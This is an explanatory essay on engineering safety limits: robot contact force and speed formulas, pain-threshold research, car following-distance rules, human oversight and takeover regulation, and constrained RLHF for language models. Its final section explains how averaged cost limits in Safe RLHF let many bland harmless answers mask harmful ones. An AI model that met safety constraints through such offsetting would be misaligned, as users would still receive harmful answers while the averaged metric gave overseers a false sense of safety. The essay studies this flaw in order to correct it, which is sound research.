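At the shared bench, a required distance of 1.19 metres would stop the arm almost all the time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously measure the person's position and compute everywhere the person and the robot could be. These methods let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. If the task requires them to be closer, the designer has to accept that the person and the robot may touch.

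### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

*Power and force limiting* permits contact but restricts how hard the robot may hit or press. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from a model with two masses and a spring. The masses are the effective masses of the robot (m_R) and the body part (m_H), meaning the share of each that takes part in the impact. The spring is the tissue, with stiffness k. After first contact, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force F is greatest, and the spring holds the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

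½ μ v² = F² / (2k), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at which they meet. Solving for v at the highest permitted force gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

For the hand and fingers, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce the specification's values in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*: a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The specification doubles the force limit for brief contacts, except on the face, forehead and skull. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load, which gives about 5.5 kilograms for the Franka Panda, a light research arm. For a brief blow to a hand that can move away:

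μ = (5.5 × 0.6) / (5.5 + 0.6) = 0.54 kg

v_max = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s

A hand that is trapped against the bench cannot move away. In that case the specification halves the force limit but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped hand should count as infinitely heavy, so that μ equals the robot's mass. The permitted speed depends heavily on this choice:

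| Contact | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move away | 280 N | 0.54 kg | 1.39 m/s |
| Hand trapped, specification's model | 140 N | 0.54 kg | 0.69 m/s |
| Hand trapped, unable to move | 140 N | 5.5 kg | 0.22 m/s |
| Face, free to move away | 65 N | 2.4 kg | 0.15 m/s |

A robot that cannot detect which body part it might touch has to keep to the limit for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much such caution slows the robot. Their baseline was the speed permitted for contact with a free hand when the robot's effective mass is computed for each posture. Using the fixed mass and always allowing for a trapped hand reduces the permitted speed to 14% of that baseline. Assuming that every contact could also be with the face reduces it to 5%. Designers can recover some of the lost speed through the layout of the workplace. For example, if a screen keeps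 the worker's head out of the robot arm's reach, the designer can use the limits for hands and arms.

When the hand is free to move, making the robot lighter raises the permitted speed only slightly, because μ depends mostly on the hand's small mass. Reducing the robot's effective mass from 5.5 to 2.9 kilograms raises the permitted speed by about 4% for a free hand and by 38% for a hand that cannot move.

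The same force hurts more on a smaller area, so the standard limits pressure as well as force. According to Zanella and colleagues, the permitted speed under a pressure limit is proportional to the contact area, so a gripper pad of 2 square centimetres may move twice as fast as one of 1 square centimetre. An arm that is slow enough with a rounded gripper may therefore be too fast when it holds a thin metal part.

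### How well the contact formula predicts real forces

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the formula on four commercial robots. They drove each robot into a measuring device that stood in for a trapped hand. The formula predicted at most 280 newtons at the speeds they used, which were slightly lower than it allows. The device recorded between 228 and 427 newtons, and five of the eight readings were over 280. For the one robot with a full dynamic model, the researchers also calculated the effective mass in the direction of impact, which should have been more accurate. This gave a higher speed, and the forces reached 347 and 413 newtons.

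For a trapped back, the formula instead overestimated the force. If the published table is correct, it predicted 420 newtons at the speeds used for the hand test, but the readings ranged from 147 to 311. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the formula omits how quickly the robot detects contact and brakes, which also affects the force. They recommend measuring the force in these contacts instead of calculating it.

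Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measurement takes just over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. If an integrator has to repeat this whenever the task changes, a flexible workstation loses much of its advantage. They suggest measuring each robot's forces at many speeds and positions beforehand, so that the integrator can start close to the right speed.

### Where the pain limits come from

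ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the onset of pain. Part of the data comes from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed a small, fairly sharp metal block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits for blunt contact instead come from estimates based on older literature, and Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

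To get better data, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. They used a hand-cranked press to imitate pinching and a pendulum to imitate collisions, and increased the load until the volunteer felt slight pain. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions, so a limit based mainly on data from men may be too high for women. The study's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could damage important nerves.

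In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh with a wedge and a cylinder. The sharper wedge typically caused pain at a lower force, which suggests that one force limit for each body part is too simple. The volunteers were 19 to 32 years old and had no chronic illnesses, so the results are weak evidence of what force would hurt a 60-year-old worker with arthritis.

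Critics also disagree about whether pain is the right measure. Pain usually begins well before injury, so it is a cautious limit, and researchers can test it on volunteers. But Kirschner and colleagues object that a pain threshold does not show how severe an injury would be, which is necessary for a risk assessment. The alternative is to limit the energy that reaches the body. Existing energy limits come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about minor injuries. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports that limits for sharp contact are still missing and begins to establish them with tests on pigs' front paws.

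### How reliable the protection must be

A speed limit protects nobody if the device that enforces it fails. Engineers therefore grade each protective function by its *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), which depends largely on how often the function may fail dangerously. The levels come from another standard, ISO 13849-1. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels in the revised ISO 10218:

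| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| b | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Usual level for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard |
| c | Fewer than 3 in a million | Emergency stop |
| d | Fewer than 1 in a million | Protective stop, enabling switch, limit of 250 mm/s at reduced speed |

The protective stop needs a higher level than the emergency stop because people rely on it in normal work, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that somebody has to press. The 2011 edition generally required level d for every safety function. Designers can now depart from the defaults if a more thorough risk assessment supports it.

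The upper limit of level d matches the failure rate in the earlier fleet example, but a failed protective function does not injure anyone by itself. If a light curtain fails unnoticed, the next person to walk through it is in danger, which at a busy workstation may be a few minutes later.

The performance level adds a probability to the worst-case formulas, but the limit itself can still be wrong. A highly reliable monitor that caps the arm at 1.39 metres per second will still let it crush a trapped hand. To prevent accidental changes to such settings, the new edition requires checksums and protection against unauthorised access.

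### Following distance and blame between cars

Cars cannot keep far enough apart to rule out contact no matter what others do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). An automated car that follows these rules should never cause a crash, although others may still crash into it.

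The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can (b_max). The rear car accelerates (a) during its response time ρ and then brakes at a gentler guaranteed rate (b_min). If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 and 8:

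d = 20 + 1 + 22² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

RSS has a similar rule for the distance to the side. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and each car must then make a *proper response*, which depends on how the danger arose. If the rear car came too close in its own lane, it must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, while the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If a car cut in from the next lane, the response concerns the sideways movement that created the danger. No crash occurs if every car responds properly, and a car that fails to do so is to blame for any crash that results.

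This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of avoiding all crashes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue is impossible for any car. For example, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. The rules also require a car to avoid a crash caused by someone else if it can do so without causing another. Like safety modulo fault, though, RSS can classify a collision as someone else's fault without making it less harmful.

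The assumptions about other cars can also fail. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than it could by braking. The rear car would then need up to 81.5 metres to stop. With a gap of 56.5 metres and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the manufacturer assumes that other cars brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the distance falls from 56.5 to about 48 metres. If instead a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the distance rises to about 77 metres. The proof works for any of these values, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which ones to require.

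Cautious values cause problems too. At 20 metres per second, 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, longer than the common two-second rule. Other drivers may keep moving into this gap, and the automated car has to drop back each time. The formula also assumes the cars' positions and speeds are known, so perception errors need a separate safety argument.

### Humanoid robots and the EU's machinery law

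A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop simply by locking its brakes and switching off its motors. But a humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over if its motors lose power. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. Under the contact formula, the limit for a free hand is about half a joule. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person standing nearby, but even a small part could be far above that limit.

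A balancing robot therefore needs a fallback policy that uses power, such as crouching or stepping back and then sitting down. Its separation distance must also cover the area it could fall onto. If stopping safely depends on the balance controller, that software becomes part of the safety function and must be correspondingly reliable.

Under the revised ISO 10218, a robot arm on a mobile platform can count as an industrial robot, but the standard excludes hazards that arise from the platform's mobility. In 2025 ISO started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Such projects can be slow; the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

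In Europe, a machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission listed both parts of the revised ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers that sell a robot after that date should check whether the standard is also listed under the regulation. Where no harmonised standard covers a hazard, such as a humanoid robot falling, manufacturers have to demonstrate directly that they meet the law's general safety requirements.

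The regulation also prohibits machines whose behaviour evolves through learning from acting outside their defined task and movement space. If a self-evolving component performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale.

### Fixed limits and learned constraints

An assessor can recalculate a fixed limit by hand and test it with a force gauge. A fixed limit also applies to every contact, whereas a CMDP could keep the average force at 140 newtons while some contacts exceed 300. But fixed limits ignore most of the situation, so an arm may have to move slowly enough to be safe for a face even when only a hand is near.

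Learning can reduce this loss without changing the limits. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate the worker, then moves the robot at the highest speed the specification allows there. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot that correctly recognises a less sensitive body part, and can rule out trapping the person, could move more than ten times as fast as one that always assumes the worst case.

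The protection then depends on correct recognition. If the network mistakes a face for a free hand, the arm may move at 1.39 metres per second instead of 0.15. According to the contact formula, it would hit the face with about 600 newtons, more than nine times the limit.

It is hard to show that a learned component is reliable enough for this role. A network that checks ten images a second and makes a dangerous mistake in one image in a million would make one such mistake about every 28 hours, while performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Many of these mistakes would be harmless because the next image corrects them, but a glove or a shadow may cause the network to misread many images in a row.

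A designer can limit the consequences by setting a fixed cap that the network cannot change. For example, a screen might rule out contact with the head, and a separate monitor might limit the arm to 0.22 metres per second whenever it could trap a hand. The network could then set higher speeds only where the arm cannot trap a hand.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a test for learned safety margins. For each action, the robot predicts a lower bound on the margin, and the smallest actual margin should fall below that bound in at most a fraction α of trials. With α = 5%, about 10 misses in 200 trials would be consistent with the prediction, while 30 would show that the robot is overconfident. They also want the trials to include sensor noise, hidden body parts and conditions absent from the training data. If the robot finds no action with a positive bound, it should switch to its fallback policy.

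## Dividing control between the person and the machine

Most of the safety filters described so far correct a machine's own task policy. When the proposed command comes from a person, the designer also has to decide who may override whom, and when. There are four basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What must be true for it to add safety |
|---|---|---|
| The machine corrects the person | A car brakes when the driver does not | The machine recognises danger reliably, and its correction is safer than the person's command |
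| The person corrects the machine | A safety driver supervises a self-driving test car | The person notices the error in time and knows what to do, and the override lasts |
| The machine blends both commands | A driver and an assistance system both turn the wheel | The mixed command is itself safe |
| The machine hands over control on request | A car asks the driver to take over before the motorway ends | The machine keeps control until the person is ready, and has a fallback policy in case the person never responds |

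The same arithmetic applies to the first two. Let q be the probability that the first controller's command is dangerous, c the share of those commands that the second controller puts right, and e the probability that the second controller turns a safe command into a dangerous one. If all dangerous commands are equally harmful, the second controller adds safety only if

q · c > (1 − q) · e

The better the first controller is, the harder it is for a second one to improve safety. If one in 10,000 of a driver's commands is dangerous and the car corrects 90% of those, the car improves safety only if it makes fewer than about 9 in 100,000 safe commands dangerous. If a person supervises a machine that errs once in a million commands, and catches half of its errors, the person can make at most about one harmful override in two million commands before the supervision reduces safety.

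An override also has to stay in effect after the person releases the control. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could counter the MCAS software with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again. To prevent this, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. An AI agent that asks its user to confirm each purchase depends on the user in a similar way (see the section on language-model assistants).

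Some robots also learn from the people who correct them. Eder and colleagues point out that a worker can steer this learning towards safe behaviour, but works within reach of the robot while it is still making mistakes. The robot may also reach the demonstrated goal with a different movement, because its hand and grip differ from a person's. A safety assessment of the demonstrated movement may therefore not hold for the learned one.

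Blending usually takes a weighted average:

command = (1 − k) × person's command + k × machine's command

Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of the road. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left and the machine steers 10 degrees to the right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but blending them with k = 0.5 averages them to zero, and the car drives straight into it. A designer who blends commands therefore has to check the blended command as well as the two inputs.

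### A filter that stays close to the driver's command

A last-moment filter, which takes over only at the edge of the safe set, can cause *automation surprise*, in which the machine does something that the operator neither expected nor understands. The filter in *Safety with Agency* corrects the driver earlier and by less. At every step it solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_driver − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

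u_driver is the driver's steering, throttle and brake input, and u is the command that reaches the car. The safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever is smaller. Q(x, u) is the smallest margin the car will have if it takes u now and then drives as safely as possible. V(x) is the highest value of Q that any command can achieve. γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, limits how fast the safety value falls. The researchers used 0.7, so the value can fall by at most 30% in one step of a thirtieth of a second.

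Suppose V is 1 metre, the driver's command would reduce it to 0.5, and the filter requires at least 0.7. If Q rises evenly between the driver's command and the fallback policy's command, the filter moves the input 40% of the way towards the fallback. If V were 10 metres, a command that reduced it to 9.5 would pass unchanged. The filter therefore tends to act only when the margin is already small, and it makes larger corrections as the danger increases.

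A neural network with 133 inputs supplies Q. The researchers trained it for more than three weeks in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. When the filter searched all possible commands for the closest acceptable one, errors in the network made the results unsatisfactory, so the researchers restricted the search to 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the fallback policy's. The filter is therefore a form of blending that checks the mixed command, but it may miss a smaller correction off the line.

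### What 83 drivers did with it

The researchers divided 83 volunteers into three groups with similar driving experience. Everyone drove the Silverstone circuit against one other car, first for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter or none, and then for five more minutes without help. Before the second session, the researchers told all three groups that they might get help. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

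The researchers measured agency by calculating how much the final command differed from the driver's input and by asking participants whether they had felt in control. They measured comfort by calculating jerk (how abruptly the car's acceleration changed) and the change in the command from one step to the next, and by asking whether the drive had felt smooth.

| | No filter | Last-moment filter | Closest-command filter |
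|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 29 | 29 |
| Share of driving time with corrections | None | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average change to the driver's input | None | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The closest-command filter kept failures near zero. Its drivers left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in failures, but participants reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction with the closest-command filter than with the last-moment one. Measurements of jerk and of changes in the command were consistent with these reports.

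Whether the gentler filter preserves more agency depends on the definition of agency. It changed the driver's input by about 40% less on average but spent 50% more time intervening. The researchers define agency by the size of the corrections, but a driver who wants to be left alone might care more about how often the machine intervenes.

They also conclude that the filter does not compromise agency or comfort compared with unassisted driving. They base this on finding no significant difference, although the unassisted group had the highest average scores for both. With 25 to 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss. The study is also weak evidence about surprise, because participants' answers to the two questions on predictability were inconsistent with each other.

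After the researchers switched the filters off, average lap times rose in both assisted groups, while the unassisted group continued to improve. The differences were not significant, but they would be consistent with drivers relying on the filter instead of learning to drive well.

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the value function is correct, and the researchers did not verify the network. They claim an extremely high safety rate, but only for the drivers and track in their experiment. They also did not train the filter against an opponent who tries to cause a crash, because such an opponent could ram the car from the side and the only safe policy would be never to overtake.

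### The person as a safeguard

When a person supervises a machine, the division of work often suits the person badly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

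She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. For example, a worker who frees a jammed robot arm only once a year gets little practice at it.

More recent evidence from medicine is consistent with the loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

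### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision, at up to 130 kilometres per hour. In the 2023 text published by UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, the car must prompt the driver to take over when it can no longer continue, and escalate the request within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to bring itself to a stop, except after a severe failure.

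At top speed the car covers 361 metres in that time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car must be able to stop before a planned event such as the end of the motorway, so it has to make the request at least 524 metres ahead unless it slows down earlier.

Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not for all. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over in situations that were not urgent. The regulation allows for slow drivers by requiring the car to stop by itself, so safety does not depend on the ten seconds alone.

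The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. It may rely on signs up to 30 seconds old, and then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it requests a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after giving these signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or nearly 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car starts to stop. This is acceptable only if the system can drive safely during that time.

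The override rules differ for braking, accelerating and steering. Braking harder than the system always overrides its speed control. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. Steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration to override the system, so that a knee against the wheel does not switch it off. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

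GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving. The new UN rules keep handover for some systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software company AUTOCRYPT, these systems must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

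### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself under the supervision of a safety driver killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

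The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms could cause violent braking. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second without warning the driver. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and took the wheel too late to make a difference. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

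The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. The design relied on the driver in emergencies in which the machine held back its own response, but it gave her too little time to act. Even if the software had warned her as soon as it recognised the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds. She could have been a safeguard only by watching the road continuously, which Bainbridge had argued people cannot do for long.

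### When adding a person helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone.

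The result depended on which one was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat them both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two of the experiments illustrate the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

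People who are good at a task can often tell when the AI is wrong, but people who are worse at it than the AI override too many of its correct answers (the term e in the inequality above). Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so a person probably improves the average result on fewer tasks now.

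These results measure average performance, so they do not settle whether a person should supervise a dangerous machine. A supervisor might wrongly stop a robot arm 50 times a year, losing a few minutes each time, but once in ten years prevent it from crushing a colleague's hand. That supervisor would make the arm's average decision worse but the workplace safer. Harmless overrides, such as stopping the arm, are therefore easier to justify than overrides that can themselves cause an accident.

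### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

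- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

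*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so none of this applies yet. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

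The same regulation took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these will apply by 2 August 2028. Road vehicles were already under separate rules. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to the arm at the bench or to a car with an assistance system, although other laws may impose similar requirements on them.

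The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to enforce. *Ironies of Automation* and the Tempe crash both suggest that the way designers arrange the work causes inattention, and knowing about the bias may not protect a supervisor from it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. An assessor could ask for stronger evidence than a warning in the manual, such as a test in which supervisors must catch a stated share of planted errors in time.

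A stop button also requires a safe state for the machine to stop in, and a balancing robot or a car in a motorway lane may not have one.

### Agency as a constraint of its own

The filter in the racing study treats safety as the constraint and closeness to the driver's input as the objective. It therefore changes the input as much as it has to. A designer who considers a person's control over the machine a need in itself might limit the change instead:

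‖u_driver − u‖ ≤ m at every step

Limiting the machine's correction to a maximum size m can make an accident unavoidable. Suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), a driver steers at −1 towards a barrier, and the car needs a command of at least −0.2 to miss it. The machine must then correct by at least 0.8. If m is 0.5, it can only bring the command to −0.5, and the car hits the barrier. The machine could start making smaller corrections earlier, but it would then intervene more often, including when the driver was about to correct the mistake.

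A limit on the average is better suited to protecting a person's agency than to preventing injuries. If the average change may be at most 0.05, the machine can make a correction of 0.8 in one step out of sixteen and leave the driver alone the rest of the time. One large correction that prevents a crash does little harm to the driver's control over the whole drive, but a crushed hand is just as serious even if all the other shifts were safe.

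Agency and physical safety do not always conflict. A driver may swerve onto the verge to avoid a child that the car's sensors missed. If the filter treats leaving the road as a failure, it will steer back towards the child, so safety depends on the driver being able to override it. The designer has to weigh such cases against cases where the driver is wrong, using the same inequality as before.

How much control a person should have also depends on who bears the risk. A racing driver alone on the track may reasonably accept a higher chance of sliding into the gravel in return for full control. With another car alongside, the same choice endangers someone who has not agreed to it. A designer could therefore let the driver relax the limit at the edge of the track, but not the limit on the distance to other cars. Similarly, the worker at the bench could choose how readily the robot arm yields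 to a push, but could not raise its speed while a colleague is within reach.

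## Constraining language-model assistants and agents

A language model acts by producing text. A person reads an assistant's text and decides what to do with it, while software turns some of an agent's text into purchases, emails or running code. Designers can constrain both with the same mathematics they use for robot arms, but they have far fewer quantities to measure.

The distance in centimetres between a robot's gripper and a person's hand gives a margin to failure, but no instrument measures how close a paragraph of medical advice is to causing an injury. Most of the state is also hidden from a language model, including facts about the user. A shopping agent can read a web page but may have no information that the user's rent is due tomorrow, and a chatbot has no sensor to detect whether its user is a chemist or a child.

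The user's own decisions add another step. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe the effect of a text a in state s as a chain:

text a → resulting action u = f(s, a) → next state s′

If an agent places an order, f is the shop's software, which does the same thing every time. If an assistant tells a driver to steer left, f includes the driver, who may obey, hesitate or ignore the advice. Pandya and colleagues therefore define failure by outcomes rather than words. For a shopping agent, their margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

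This works when someone can count the outcome. Developers of general assistants usually can't, so they ask people to judge the answers instead.

### Safe RLHF as a limit on average harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness rankings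 and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

From these data, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R(x, y) and a cost model C(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. A positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. The difference between two costs determines a probability:

Pr(answer 1 is the more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

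They wanted the highest average reward with C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every possible answer. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

The designer sets the margin d. The problem is a CMDP in which a complete answer counts as one action. During training, a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for harm.

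Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and searched for new harmful prompts before the second and third. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. They also tried seven fixed penalties for harm, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty. The method covers only single answers, so it would miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

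### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Ninety have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of +5:

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 5) / 100 = −0.4

The model meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. It would fail with a margin of d = 0.5, but it could pass again without changing any harmful answers. If the 90 harmless answers became slightly blander and scored −1.2, the average would fall to −0.58.

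At the bench, limiting the average number of contacts per handover to zero would rule out every contact, because no handover can have a negative number of contacts. Safe RLHF lacks this protection because its costs can be negative. The scale also makes the average hard to interpret. A cost of 5 means that the model gives odds of about 148 to 1 that the answer is more harmful than a borderline one. It does not measure an amount of injury that five bland answers could offset.

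Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They replace each cost C with max(0, C), so that harmless answers count as zero. In the example, the average becomes 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5, which exceeds the limit. If the limit on this new average is 0, harmful answers must have probability zero.

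Training scores harmless answers only on helpfulness, so making a harmless answer blander does not raise its score. Harmful answers also incur a penalty, whose weight can rise but never fall. The proof that this is equivalent to a limit on every answer assumes the weight can grow without bound. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap the weight, so a harmful answer's helpfulness may still outweigh its penalty.

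They compared the two methods on two small models:

| | Average cost | Harmless according to the cost model | Harmless according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
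| Llama3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The compensation is large in practice. Llama3.2-3B, trained with Safe RLHF, was well within the limit on average, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of its answers as harmful. The rectified method reduced that share without making the models less helpful than they were before training. But the same cost model had guided the training, so its ratings are probably too favorable. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the rectified models' answers as unsafe.

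### More confidence in the same average

A developer measures the average cost on a sample of answers, so the true average could be over the limit even if the measured one is not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a final test. They set some prompts aside, train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then calculate an upper bound from its answers to the unused prompts:

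U = mean + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of answers and t depends on the required confidence. If U is above the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

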